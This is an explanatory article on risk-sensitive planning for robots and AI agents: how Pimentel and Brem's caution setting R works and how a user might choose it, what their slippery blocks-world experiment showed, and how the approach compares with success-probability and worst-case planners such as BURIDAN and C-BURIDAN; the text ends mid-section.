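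The coefficient can vary greatly depending on whether outcomes include existing wealth. In one of Wakker's examples, a person with a coefficient of 0.06 would give up 1 unit of money to avoid a coin toss between 200 and 400. Adding 100,000 units of existing wealth to both outcomes raises the coefficient needed for the same sacrifice to 20. This helps explain why macroeconomists commonly use coefficients of about 2, while laboratory experiments with stakes of up to $200 usually find coefficients between 0 and 1. When Meyer and Meyer adjusted several published estimates to a common definition of the outcome, much of the disagreement disappeared.

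Changing the top of the scale, by contrast, does not change any choice. If the designer adds a state better than the current best, every V and every certainty equivalent shrinks by the same factor.

Pimentel and Brem state that their approach defines robustness independently of particular domains and planning algorithms. It is independent of algorithms because R fixes how the planner ranks conditional plans, and any algorithm that finds the highest-ranked plan will do equally well by that ranking. It is only partly independent of domains. A designer can apply the formula to blocks, rovers or coffee deliveries without changing it, but the same value of R, such as 0.5, may represent quite different willingness to take risks in two domains, or in two descriptions of the same domain.

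A designer could make settings comparable across problems by measuring value the same way each time and setting V = 0 at the same real outcome, such as the loss of the robot, even in tasks where the robot could not be lost. With exponential utility, the position of zero doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every outcome's value doesn't change which plan is chosen, but the caution setting depends on the unit of measurement instead.

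### How a user could choose R

Pimentel and Brem leave the user to choose R and give no method for doing so. One option is to set a default. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does this in its written traits for AI agents, which include a single caution number for an exponential utility function over changes in dollars. The agent should use 0.01 unless its developers or operator specify another figure. It applies this caution only to its own resources and follows the user's attitude to risk when handling the user's. A default is reasonable when outcomes are measured in a familiar unit such as dollars, but a default for R would mean little because R's effect depends on what the designer has listed as the worst state.

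The alternative is to ask. Koenig and Simmons write that a planner's utility function has to come from the individual decision-maker, and they describe the usual kind of question. The questioner offers a sure outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then varies the chance of winning until the person has no preference. If that happens at probability p, the sure outcome has utility p. Since Pimentel and Brem's function has only one unknown, a single answer determines it:

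V^(1−R) = p, so R = 1 − ln p / ln V

A user may find it easier to keep the gamble at even chances and name the sure value c that is equally good. Then R = 1 − ln 0.5 / ln c, so c = 0.5 gives R = 0, c = 0.25 gives R = 0.5, and c = 0.1 gives R ≈ 0.70. The questions should describe actual outcomes, such as a stuck rover or a half-finished tower, because few people know intuitively how good or bad V = 0.25 is.

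Every answer above 0 and up to 0.5 yields an allowed R, so the designer needs a second question to find out if the power function is wrong for the user. Someone who answered 0.25 should be indifferent between a sure 0.4 and the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1. If this person would be indifferent at a sure 0.2 instead, no allowed R fits both answers, and the designer needs a different utility function or a different zero.

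Questions about the worst state can also fail. Wakker reports that when the bad outcome is immediate death, people often refuse any risk of it, so their answers can't be used to work out how they value the outcomes in between. Wakker advises using a bad outcome that is better than death. For a planner, this would mean asking about gambles such as the one between 0.9 and 0.1 from the start, and finding R by trial from the table of certainty equivalents.

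The designer has to choose the values before the user chooses R, so the two of them can also count the same reluctance to gamble twice. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) describes someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss between eight oranges and none. The toss averages four oranges, but perhaps the first three mean as much to this person as the next five. Three oranges are then halfway up the scale of value, at V = 0.5, and the person's answer gives R = 0. If the designer had made V proportional to the number of oranges, three would have V = 0.375 and the same answer would give R ≈ 0.29. Both versions predict the same choice. The mistake would be to combine them, setting V(3) = 0.5 because extra oranges matter less and then R = 0.29 because the person values the toss at only three oranges.

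Dyer and Sarin's account also shows why V has no natural zero. Judgements of this kind compare differences in value, such as the gain from going from no oranges to three with the gain from going from three to eight. The designer can learn from them that one improvement matters twice as much as another, but not which state should count as zero, because adding a constant to every value leaves the differences unchanged.

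*Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988) notes that people are often uncomfortable with questions about gambles. Their answers may also be inconsistent, so it helps to ask several questions. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a person's attitude to risk from a series of choices between two options. It assumes that the person picks the option they truly prefer more than half the time, but not always. A second parameter represents how reliable the choices are, which may depend on tiredness or on how well people know their own preferences. The method fits a different measure of risk from Pimentel and Brem's, but a designer could treat answers about R the same way and look for the value that best explains them all. If the answers leave a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, the designer can run the planner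 at both ends to see whether the plan changes. If the plan stays the same, as it often will, the exact figure doesn't matter.

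## What did the blocks-world experiment show?

Pimentel and Brem tested their planner on a simulated robot hand that builds towers from five blocks. They made one plan at R = 0.5 and another at R = 0.6, then ran both many times. The second plan had a slightly lower average value but much steadier results.

### The slippery blocks world

The experiment uses the blocks world from the earlier examples, which Pimentel and Brem call "slippery", and adds two actions. Unstacking a block is as unreliable as picking one up, and putting a block down on the table always works.

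The blocks are numbered 1 to 5, and each block's number is its worth. The value of a state is the sum of each block's worth times its height, where a block on the table has height 1, a block on top of it has height 2, and so on. A block in the hand adds nothing. The best states are therefore tall towers with the valuable blocks near the top. There is no goal to reach, and any arrangement is a possible result.

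The robot starts with block 3 on block 2, block 1 on block 4, and block 5 alone:

```
 3   1
 2   4   5
```

This is worth 2×1 + 3×2 + 4×1 + 1×2 + 5×1 = 19. The depth limit of six actions allows at most three moves of two actions each.

### Two ways to build a tower

If every action works, both plans end with all five blocks in one tower, but the base and the stacking order differ. The plan for R = 0.5 puts block 1 on block 3, block 5 on block 1, and then block 4 on block 5. The plan for R = 0.6 first puts block 5 on block 1, then adds block 3 and block 2.

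| Successful moves | Value, R = 0.5 plan | Value, R = 0.6 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 20 | 29 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 51 | 43 |

Both best results need six successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.72⁶, or about 0.14. The plans differ in what the robot has achieved if an action fails before then. The first plan starts by moving the least valuable block, which gains one point. The main benefit of this move comes later, when block 5 can go on the fourth level instead of the third. Four actions have to work before block 5 is in place, and the chance of that without a failure is about 0.27. The second plan needs only two successes to raise block 5, with a chance of 0.52, and this gains ten points at once. After that, the robot moves only blocks 3 and 2, so it can gain or lose fewer points.

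Even under the bolder plan, the robot does not try to build the most valuable tower it could. Putting block 4 on before block 5 would give 52 points instead of 51. But if the last move then failed, the robot would have raised block 4 and not block 5, leaving it with at most 32 points instead of at most 35.

These are only the paths on which nothing goes wrong. If the first pick-up fails, five actions remain, enough for two moves and one spare action. Working through the tree by hand shows that both plans then do the same thing and go for block 5, so they differ only in the 72% of runs where the first action works.

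### Ten thousand runs

Pimentel and Brem ran each plan 10,000 times in simulation, using the planner's probability of 0.72 to decide at random whether each action succeeded.

| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final value | 32.06 | 31.50 |
| Standard deviation | 9.67 | 6.82 |

Raising R lowered the mean by 0.56, which is under 2%, and the standard deviation by about 29%. The difference in means is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because it is nearly five times its standard error. The standard error of each mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which is about 0.097 for one plan and 0.068 for the other. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.097² + 0.068²) ≈ 0.118.

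The problem is also small enough to solve exactly. Using the printed operators and averaging over every branch gives means of 32.15 and 31.57 and standard deviations of 9.80 and 6.85, close to the simulated figures. It also gives the chance of each kind of result:

| Final value | R = 0.5 plan | R = 0.6 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 14% | 0% |
| 35 to 43 | 29% | 43% |
| 23 to 34 | 40% | 50% |
| Below 23 | 17% | 7% |

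Both plans have a 43% chance of scoring at least 35. The cautious plan gives up the chance of scoring 51 but more than halves the chance of a very poor result. Pimentel and Brem suggest using it when the user wants to "guarantee" a score above 20, although about one run in fourteen still ends at 19 or 17.

Some of the poor results, such as the score of 23, come from the depth limit. Pimentel and Brem give 23 as the worst score with block 5 in its intended place, and it is the value of that state when the hand has also just lifted block 3. With one action left and nothing in its hand, the robot would do best to stop at 29. But the plan has to use every action, so the robot tries to lift something, and lifting block 3 lowers the score least.

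### How close the choice was

In this problem, the effect of changing R is more abrupt than gradual, as it was when the robot had to choose between retrying and settling. The 29% drop in the spread for a change of 0.1 in R therefore doesn't mean that the spread changes steadily with R.

The point where the plan changes depends on which state counts as V = 0, which Pimentel and Brem don't give for the test. The natural choice is the worst possible state, with block 5 in the hand and the others on the table, which is worth 10. With that zero, the exact calculation gives the same two plans as theirs, but the two were nearly tied both times. At R = 0.5, the bolder plan has a certainty equivalent of 31.01 points, against 30.96 for the cautious one. At R = 0.6, the figures are 30.77 and 30.83. The plan changes at about R = 0.55.

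The bolder plan also has the highest mean, so a risk-neutral planner would choose it too. In this problem, a user who moved from R = 0 to R = 0.5, halfway up the scale, would therefore get the same plan, with no extra caution.

The position of the zero matters here, as it did for the single gambles. If the designer had set V = 0 at 0 points instead of 10, the planner would have preferred the bolder plan at R = 0.6 too, and the experiment would have shown no difference between its two settings.

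Koenig and Simmons examined this switching more fully in their own blocks world, where the aim is to reach one of seven goal states quickly. Moving a block takes one minute but works only 10% of the time; otherwise the block falls on the table. Painting a block takes three minutes and never fails. Painting two blocks reaches a goal in exactly six minutes, while a plan that relies on moving blocks averages 21 minutes but might take only three. Using a different utility function, they worked out the best plan for every setting from risk-neutral to extremely risk-seeking and found that it changed only twice. A user can learn from the full range which settings make a difference, but not from two settings alone.

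### When actions fail more often than planned

In the other test, Pimentel and Brem kept the same two plans but changed how often the actions worked. They ran each plan 1,000 times at success probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The planner had assumed 0.72, so this tested what happens when its probabilities are wrong.

They present the results only as a graph of average value against success probability. The two ends follow from the rules. At 0 the robot never lifts anything, so both plans stay at 19, and at 1 they reach 51 and 43. The exact calculation fills in some points between:

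| True chance of success | Mean, R = 0.5 plan | Mean, R = 0.6 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| 0.5 | 24.9 | 25.6 |
| 0.72 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 42.4 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 51 | 43 |

The lines cross where the hand works about 66% of the time. If the designer has slightly overestimated the hand and it really works 65% of the time, the cautious plan is better on average as well as steadier. This gives some support to the idea that a plan made to withstand bad luck also withstands a bad estimate. The benefit is small, though, as the cautious plan never leads by as much as one point. It trails by four points if the hand works 90% of the time and by eight if the hand never fails.

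Differences this small are hard to detect with 1,000 runs. At 0.72, the true difference between the two means is only 0.58, and the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 0.37.

The test is also mild, because all the actions become more or less reliable together and the robot still sees the result of each one and follows the right branch. A different plan might be better for a hand that was good at lifting but bad at stacking. Pimentel and Brem also did not make new plans for the changed probabilities, so the graph does not show how much a correct estimate would have helped.

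Their graph also doesn't show which success probabilities are likely. In *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues take a fixed plan and vary its starting conditions, which they draw from historical data or a model of the uncertainty. They then count how often the plan still gets acceptably close to its goal, and calculate a confidence interval for that proportion. A user of the slippery blocks world could do something similar. If past trials of the hand suggested a success rate between 0.6 and 0.7, the averages at 0.1 and 1 would hardly matter, and the two plans would do almost equally well on average. The cautious plan's smaller spread would then be a good reason to choose it.

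### Errors in the printed account

The paper is inconsistent about what happens when an action fails. According to the text, a failed action leaves the state unchanged, but in the printed stacking operator, the block drops on the table. The simulations must have used the version in which the block drops. If a failed stack left the block in the hand, the same two openings would average about 33.0 and 33.2 points. Both figures are far outside the sampling error of the printed means, and their order is reversed.

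One of the scores also looks wrong. Pimentel and Brem write that the bolder plan scores 13 if only its first three actions succeed. By then blocks 2, 3 and 1 form a tower worth 11, block 4 is on the table and block 5 is in the hand, for a total score of 15. If the robot then drops block 5 while trying to stack it, the score is 20. The mistake makes the bolder plan look a little worse than it is, but it doesn't affect the simulated results.

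The remaining slips are harmless. The text gives every action the same chance of success, although putting a block down never fails, and the list of actions has the robot "pick up" blocks 1 and 3 from other blocks, where it should use the unstacking operator.

### How much one small test can support

In the main test, the planner and the simulator used the same probabilities, so if the program was correct, the simulated averages had to agree with the planner's calculation. The 10,000 runs are a good check on the program and a clear illustration of what R does, but they are weak evidence that the method is useful. Pimentel and Brem used only one domain, one starting arrangement and two settings, and they compared the planner only with itself. A planner that maximised the chance of scoring at least 23, for instance, might have matched the cautious plan without any utility function.

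Later researchers made such comparisons routine. *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (2011) describes a 2004 competition in which seven planners each had five minutes per problem. The 24 problems included a blocks world with unreliable actions. Blocks that fall on the table also became a standard test. In the version used in *ASNets* (2019), a block falls 25% of the time when the gripper picks it up or places it on another.

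*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used the other failure rule, in which a failed action changes nothing, and set the failure rate at 20%. Its planner combines a language model with a tree search that tracks the full range of possible results. Deng and colleagues compared it with five other methods on 401 blocks-world tasks, using three language models and five random seeds. With one of the models, it succeeded 56% of the time on tasks that need at least six steps, compared with 34% for the best rival. This evidence is much broader than Pimentel and Brem's, but Deng and colleagues scored each blocks-world task as a success or a failure, so their figures do not show whether a planner would accept a slightly lower average to avoid the worst results.

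## How does this differ from maximising the chance of success?

In the slippery blocks world, some arrangements are better than others, but none is the goal. Most planners of the time judged a plan by whether it reached a goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 AI Planning Systems conferences and found 67 papers that described a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal held at the end, and all successful plans were equally good. When actions can fail, the obvious extension is to judge a plan by its probability of reaching the goal. Several researchers built planners that did this at about the same time as Pimentel and Brem built theirs.

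### Planners that stop when success is likely enough

*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) presents BURIDAN, a planner that takes a goal, a set of actions, the probabilities of the possible starting states, and a threshold. BURIDAN returns a fixed list of actions whose chance of reaching the goal is at least the threshold, if such a list exists.

In their example, a robot needs to be holding a block, and its gripper is dry with probability 0.7. Picking up the block works 95% of the time with a dry gripper and 50% of the time with a wet one. A plan that consists only of picking up the block therefore succeeds with probability

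0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

The user has asked for 0.9, so BURIDAN tries to improve the plan. The robot can also dry its gripper, which works with probability 0.8. Doing this first raises the chance of a dry gripper to 0.94, and the plan then succeeds with probability

0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.923

This is above the threshold, so BURIDAN stops.

BURIDAN works backwards from the goal. It looks for an action that could put the block in the robot's hand, then for ways to make that action more likely to work. A classical planner needs only one action to produce a fact, but BURIDAN may need several sources for the same fact, because each one only makes it more probable. In the example, the gripper may be dry because it was dry at the start or because the robot dried it. Pimentel and Brem's planner has no goal to work back from, so it goes forward through every action possible in each state,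 including those unrelated to the task.

A planner with a threshold searches for a plan that is good enough, not the best one. If the user had set the threshold at 0.8, BURIDAN could have stopped at a plan with a 0.815 chance of success, even though one more action would have cut the chance of failure by more than half.

BURIDAN's robot learns nothing while it acts. *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution* (Draper, Hanks and Weld) extends the planner to C-BURIDAN, which can add branches and observations to a plan, though the observations may be wrong. In the paper's example, a factory robot has to process a widget, paint it and notify the supervisor. Processing means shipping a sound widget or rejecting a flawed one. The widget is flawed with probability 0.3. The robot cannot see flaws, but it can inspect the widget for blemishes, and at the start a widget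 is blemished exactly when it is flawed. The inspection misses 10% of blemishes and gives no false positives.

If painting always works, a robot that ships every widget succeeds with probability 0.7. A robot that inspects first, then ships or rejects according to the report, fails only when it misses the blemish on a flawed widget. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.97. In the full problem, painting works only 95% of the time, and the two probabilities of success fall to 0.665 and 0.9215. With a success threshold of 0.8, C-BURIDAN has to find the branching plan.

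C-BURIDAN reaches this plan by resolving a conflict between shipping and rejecting. Both actions turn an unprocessed widget into a processed one, so whichever the robot does first prevents the other from working. The planner can put them in separate branches, but the robot then needs an observation to choose between them, so the planner adds the inspection. It has to put the inspection before the painting, because paint hides a blemish without fixing the flaw. The branches then rejoin, since the robot notifies the supervisor in either case. In Pimentel and Brem's tree, that last step would appear once in each branch.

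*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 2013; originally from 1994) starts with a planner that already produces branches and uses probabilities to decide which ones to finish. The user sets an acceptable chance of failure, ε. The planner works on the most probable unfinished branch first, because that branch can add most to the chance of success, and stops when the finished branches succeed with a total probability of at least 1 − ε.

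Their example is a skier who can drive to either of two resorts, Snowbird or Park City. There is a blizzard with probability 0.1. Each mountain road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. A plan to drive to Snowbird therefore succeeds with probability

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.9091

If ε is 0.1, the planner has finished. If ε is 0.05, it needs another branch for when the road to Snowbird is closed. Going to Park City instead adds less than 1% to the chance of success, because a closed road almost certainly means a blizzard, which has probably closed the other road too. A planner that treated the two roads as independent would calculate that this branch adds 0.0909 × 0.9091, or about 8%. It would then stop with a calculated success rate of 99%, although the true rate was 92%. To avoid such mistakes, Goldman and Boddy's fuller design builds a model of these dependencies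 alongside the plan.

They also mention a third option, flying to Switzerland, and assume in a footnote that the skier is wealthy and doesn't have to be at work on Monday. This assumption is necessary because the planner's only goal is for the skier to go skiing, and neither the fare nor the missed work affects whether a plan achieves that goal.

### What a goal leaves out

Maximising the chance of success is a special case of maximising expected utility. Give every outcome that reaches the goal a utility of 1 and every other outcome a utility of 0. Then

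EU = P(goal) × 1 + P(no goal) × 0 = P(goal)

The two utilities don't have to be 1 and 0, as long as the goal has the higher one. Haddawy and Hanks proved in earlier work that only a utility function with two such values guarantees that the plan with the better chance of success also has the higher expected utility. For example, suppose two outcomes both reach the goal, but one has a utility of 1 and the other 0.8, while failure has 0. A plan that always produces the 0.8 outcome never fails and has an expected utility of 0.8. A plan that produces the better outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails has a higher expected utility of 0.9.

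With only two values, Pimentel and Brem's caution setting stops working. V is always 0 or 1, and raising either number to the power 1 − R leaves it unchanged, so every value of R gives the same plan. The user's attitude to risk then depends on where the user draws the line between success and failure. Suppose a success-probability planner had to choose between the two plans from the slippery blocks world. The exact calculation for that problem gives these chances of success:

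| Goal | R = 0.5 plan | R = 0.6 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Score at least 23 | 83% | **93%** |
| Score at least 35 | 43% | 43% |
| Score 51 | **14%** | 0% |

A planner that maximises the chance of success chooses the cautious plan when the goal is modest and the bold plan when it is ambitious. A user who raised the goal from 23 to 51, hoping for a better tower, would also accept more risk, perhaps without realising it.

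A two-valued utility assigns partial success the same value as failure. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of asking for three books from the library and wanting the other two if one is out. If the goal is to have all three, a planner has no reason to fetch any once it is clear that one is missing. The goal also leaves out resource use, so among plans that are equally likely to succeed, a planner with no other criterion could choose the one that uses the most fuel.

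Failures can also differ in how bad they are, as with the rover that risked getting stuck. C-BURIDAN's widget plan fails 7.85% of the time. In about 4.9% of all runs the robot handles the widget correctly but the painting fails, in about 2.9% it ships a flawed but painted widget, and in the remaining 0.15% both go wrong. A manufacturer would probably mind the flawed shipments much more than the missing paint. C-BURIDAN counts them equally, so it would not rate a plan any higher for halving the flawed shipments if the number of unpainted widgets rose by the same amount. Its plan also has the robot paint widgets that it is about to reject, because the goal includes paint. Draper and colleagues acknowledged that their problem considers only whether the goal is satisfied, and hoped to add explicit utility models later.

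Some researchers use "robust" to mean likely to succeed. In *Computing Robust Plans in Continuous Domains*, Fritz and McIlraith (2009) define the robustness of a fixed list of actions as the probability that it achieves its goal, and their planner searches for the list with the highest probability. In one of their examples, a shopper will have 11 units of money at the market, and the price there will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, so the shopper will be able to buy the item with probability 0.76. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) offers two utility functions. The efficiency function is 1 divided by the cost of an action that succeeds, and 0 for a failure. The robustness function is the probability of success.

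Defining robustness as the probability of success doesn't capture the "graceful degradation" that Pimentel and Brem had in mind. A shopper who can't afford the goods might go home with the money or might have spent it all on the journey. If two plans lead to these different outcomes but have the same chance of buying the goods, the definition counts them as equally robust. For Pimentel and Brem, robustness is about how the plans differ when they fail.

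### The case for a threshold

Goldman and Boddy accept that maximising expected utility is "in an ideal sense, the Right Thing". They chose a threshold partly because engineers who design risky systems often find a utility model infeasible or undesirable, and instead require the chance of failure over some period of use to stay below a stated bound. A bound is easier to agree on. Two managers who can't settle how many unpainted widgets are as bad as one flawed shipment might still agree that a process must work 95% of the time.

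Their other reason is that nobody has found a mechanical way to turn goals into utilities. If the goal is to have block A on block B, a planner can't work out from it the value of having A on the table and B in the hand. A person has to supply that value and the value of every other state in which a plan might end.

A threshold can also save computation. With ε at 0.1, the ski planner never has to plan for a closed road. Pimentel and Brem's planner works out a response to every outcome within its depth limit, even improbable ones, unless it can reject the action that leads to them. Goldman and Boddy expected the cutoff to save more work than calculating probabilities would add, but they were still implementing their methods and reported no tests.

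These are good reasons when all failures are about equally bad and the plans that meet the bound take about the same effort. A bound limits how often a plan fails, but not how bad each failure is. It can also treat plans very differently when their chances of success are almost equal. With a threshold of 0.9, a planner rejects a plan that takes little effort and works 89.9% of the time, but accepts one that takes far more effort and works 90.1% of the time. The user still has to choose the threshold, and choosing between 0.9 and 0.95 means judging how much effort a lower risk is worth. An expected-utility planner needs the same judgement, but the user states it more directly.

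### Building a utility function from goals

Haddawy and Hanks wanted to keep what was useful about goals. A goal is short and easy to state, and it tells a planner which facts matter, so the planner can work backwards from them. A planner with an arbitrary utility function may have no such guidance. In the worst case it has to complete a plan, calculate all its possible outcomes, score them, and then start again with another plan. Haddawy and Hanks therefore proposed a utility function that is made up of goals but allows degrees of success. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

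U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + k_r U_r

Each of U₁ to Uₙ measures how well a plan's outcome satisfies one goal, and U_r measures the resources used or gained. The weights set the rate at which the user would trade one for another. The function applies to the whole course of events, not only the final state, so it can account for when things happen.

For goals that consist of facts, the user lists the degrees of success and gives each a number. If the goal is to have block B on a red block, for example, the user might give 1 for a red block, 0.7 for a block of any other colour, and 0 if B is not on a block. BURIDAN's goals are the special case with only two degrees of success, numbered 0 and 1.

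For goals with deadlines, the user also sets how quickly success loses its value. In one example, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse by a deadline. Late deliveries still count, but their value declines steadily over 40 minutes. Haddawy and Hanks's figures are equivalent to giving 40 points for each ton in the first minute, 39 in the second, and so on down to 1 in the last. They compare two plans that each deliver two tons:

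- One has an even chance of delivering both tons in the first minute (80 points) or one ton in each of the first two minutes (79 points). Its average is 79.5.
- The other has a 40% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute (80 points) and a 60% chance of delivering both in the second (78 points). Its average is 78.8.

The first plan is slightly better because its deliveries tend to arrive earlier. A planner that maximises the chance of delivering four tons would score both plans zero, because neither ever delivers more than two.

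A weighted sum is valid only if the user values each goal separately. If a truck must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., and neither is any use without the other, adding a score for loading to a score for fuelling would give credit for a useless truck. Haddawy and Hanks treat the two conditions as parts of one goal, which scores 1 only if both hold. Whether goals are separate depends on what the user values, not on what is possible. If the only road to a depot is muddy, a truck may be unable to arrive both clean and on time, but the user can still value cleanness and punctuality separately, and the probabilities should account for the effect of the mud.

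This is a good answer to the complaint that goals are too crude, but only a partial answer to Goldman and Boddy. The user still has to answer questions about gambles to set the weights and scores. Haddawy and Hanks reduce the number of questions by dividing the problem into parts that the user can consider one at a time, but translating goals into utilities still isn't mechanical.

They showed that a planner can use the structure. Their DRIPS planner evaluates groups of similar plans together, such as all those that make a single delivery. It calculates a range for each group's expected utility and drops a group if the top of its range is below the bottom of another's. In a version of the tomato problem with 41 possible plans, DRIPS had to calculate the exact expected utility of only 12. Another planner, PYRRHUS, assumes that actions always work but searches for the best plan, allowing for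 deadlines and resources. On 13 cargo-delivery problems, rules of thumb developed for reaching goals quickly also sped up the search for the best plan, generally by more than they had sped up the original task. Kushmerick and colleagues hoped to combine BURIDAN with an early version of this utility model.

### Turning costs into chances of failure

A success-probability planner can take account of costs after all if someone first rewrites the problem in the right way. Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 how to do this for a risk-seeking user with an exponential utility function. The utility of reaching the goal at a total cost of c is

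U = γ^(−c), where γ > 1

A larger γ represents a more risk-seeking user. With this kind of utility function, costs the robot has already incurred never affect what it should do next.

The utility of a path through the plan is a product with one factor for each step, just as its probability is, because γ^(−(c₁+c₂)) = γ^(−c₁) × γ^(−c₂) for two steps with costs c₁ and c₂. The rewriting multiplies the probability of each outcome by γ^(−cost), and then sets all costs to zero. The new probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to less than 1, so the remainder goes to a sink, which is a *dead end* (a state from which the goal can no longer be reached). For any plan, the chance of reaching the goal in the new problem equals the expected utility in the old one.

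In the paper's blocks world, a one-minute move works with probability 0.1 and drops the block with probability 0.9. With γ = 2, the rewriting halves these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.45, and the other 0.5 goes to the sink. The new problem is like the old one, except that the robot has an even chance of breaking down for good in every minute of work, so it should favour plans that might finish soon.

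Suppose the robot can reach the goal in exactly six minutes, or can keep trying a single move until it works, which takes ten minutes on average. In the new problem, the six-minute plan succeeds with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 0.016. If x is the chance that repeated tries succeed, then

x = 0.05 + 0.45x, so x = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.091

A planner that maximises the chance of success chooses to keep trying. For a user with γ = 2, this gamble is as good as finishing in about three and a half minutes for certain. With γ below about 1.2, a planner that maximises expected utility would choose the six-minute plan.

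In Koenig and Simmons's full problem, which has 162 states, the best plan changes twice as γ rises:

| Setting | Best plan | Average time | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, and γ up to about 2.5 | Paint two blocks | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| γ from about 2.5 to about 98 | A risky plan | 19.3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| γ above about 98 | A riskier plan | 21 minutes | 3 minutes |

The six-minute plan has the lowest average time, so a risk-neutral planner chooses it. More risk-seeking planners choose a plan that takes more than three times as long on average because it has a chance of finishing in three minutes. A third plan, which averages 13 minutes, falls between these two but is not the best at any risk setting.

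In the rewritten problem, finishing late and never finishing are both ways of ending in the sink, so a risk-seeking planner may risk never finishing to avoid finishing late. Koenig and Simmons give an example with γ = 2. One action reaches the goal at a cost of 1 half the time and otherwise strands the robot, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. Another reaches the goal for certain at a cost of 3, but its utility is only 1/8, so the planner chooses the first. This is reasonable in a race where only first place counts, but it would be a poor choice for most robots.

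The rewriting doesn't work for a cautious user. Risk aversion requires a γ between 0 and 1 (and a minus sign in front of the utility), so multiplying by γ^(−cost) makes the numbers larger. With γ = 1/2, the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 1.8, which are not probabilities and which BURIDAN could not use. Koenig and Simmons could still solve such problems using the standard methods for Markov decision processes, with some extra care. But the conversion to a success-probability problem works only for risk-seeking users, whom Pimentel and Brem excluded when they ruled out negative values of R. Planners for cautious users have to work with the exponential function itself. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this with a tree search that can come as close to the best plan as the user wants.

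## How does this differ from planning for the worst case?

A very cautious user can also leave probabilities out altogether. A worst-case planner needs a list of what each action might do, but not how likely each outcome is, and it plans as if the worst could always happen. If the list is complete, the user gets a guarantee that the plan will reach its goal or end no worse than some stated value. (A planner can also guard against the worst probabilities that might be true, which is a separate problem.)

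### Plans that cannot fail

A *conformant* plan is a fixed list of actions that needs no sensing and works in every state the robot might be in. Smith and Weld (1998) point out in *Conformant Graphplan* that it may be hard to tell whether an instrument is sterile but easy to sterilise it anyway.

Smith and Weld's main example is a well-known puzzle in which one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. The robot doesn't know which package it is, so it dunks both. Their planner finds this plan by keeping a separate record for each possible world, one with the bomb in the first package and one with it in the second. The robot can't tell which world is real, so when the planner picks an action to solve the problem in one world, it has to check what the same action would do in the other.

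Sometimes this check rules out every plan. Suppose dunking a package clogs the toilet, and nothing can go into a clogged toilet. The robot can then dunk only one package, and neither choice is certain to work. If the bomb were in the first package with probability 0.99, dunking that one would be sensible, and BURIDAN would accept this plan at any threshold up to 0.99. Smith and Weld's planner does not represent probabilities, so it returns no plan.

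A robot that can see what has happened can follow a plan with branches. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues distinguish three kinds of plan in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003). A *weak* plan has some chance of reaching the goal, and a *strong* plan is certain to reach it. A *strong cyclic* plan works by trial and error. It might go on for a long time, but success always remains possible, and if the plan ends, it ends at the goal.

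*FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) describes the standard way to find strong plans. The planner starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state in which some action leads into the set whatever its outcome, until there is nothing more to add. Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B, and the hand may drop A. When the hand is holding A, stacking either reaches the goal or leaves A on the table, a state outside the set. The planner therefore can't add the holding state and concludes that no strong plan exists.

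The robot could keep picking A up and stacking it until it stays in place, which is a strong cyclic plan. Its guarantee depends on fairness, the assumption that an action taken infinitely often produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. This is false if the gripper cannot lift a particular block at all. Even when it is true, it doesn't limit how long bad luck can last. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) shows that when every step has a cost, a plan that undoes an earlier action has a finite worst-case cost only if it cannot enter a loop.

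Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping program that has placed an order and has to get back to the state where the item is in its basket. If the item has already shipped, returning it costs 10, searching for it again costs 1, and adding it to the basket costs 1, for a total of 12. But the item may sell out before the program can add it, and then the program has to search again. This could happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no limit. The researchers suggest that such a program should ask a person before it takes an action that it may be unable to undo at an acceptable cost.

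When no strong plan exists, Aminof and colleagues look for a best-effort plan, meaning one that no other plan *dominates*. One plan dominates another if it reaches the goal whenever the other does, and also in some cases where the other doesn't. A best-effort plan always exists. The robot can follow a strong plan wherever it has one and a weak plan elsewhere. Without probabilities, though, the planner may have no reason to prefer a weak plan that nearly always works to one that relies on a very unlikely outcome.

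### Letting nature choose

These planners all need a goal. When some final states are merely better than others, a worst-case planner can use *max-min search*, which is Pimentel and Brem's calculation with one change. At each action it takes the smallest value among the outcomes instead of the average:

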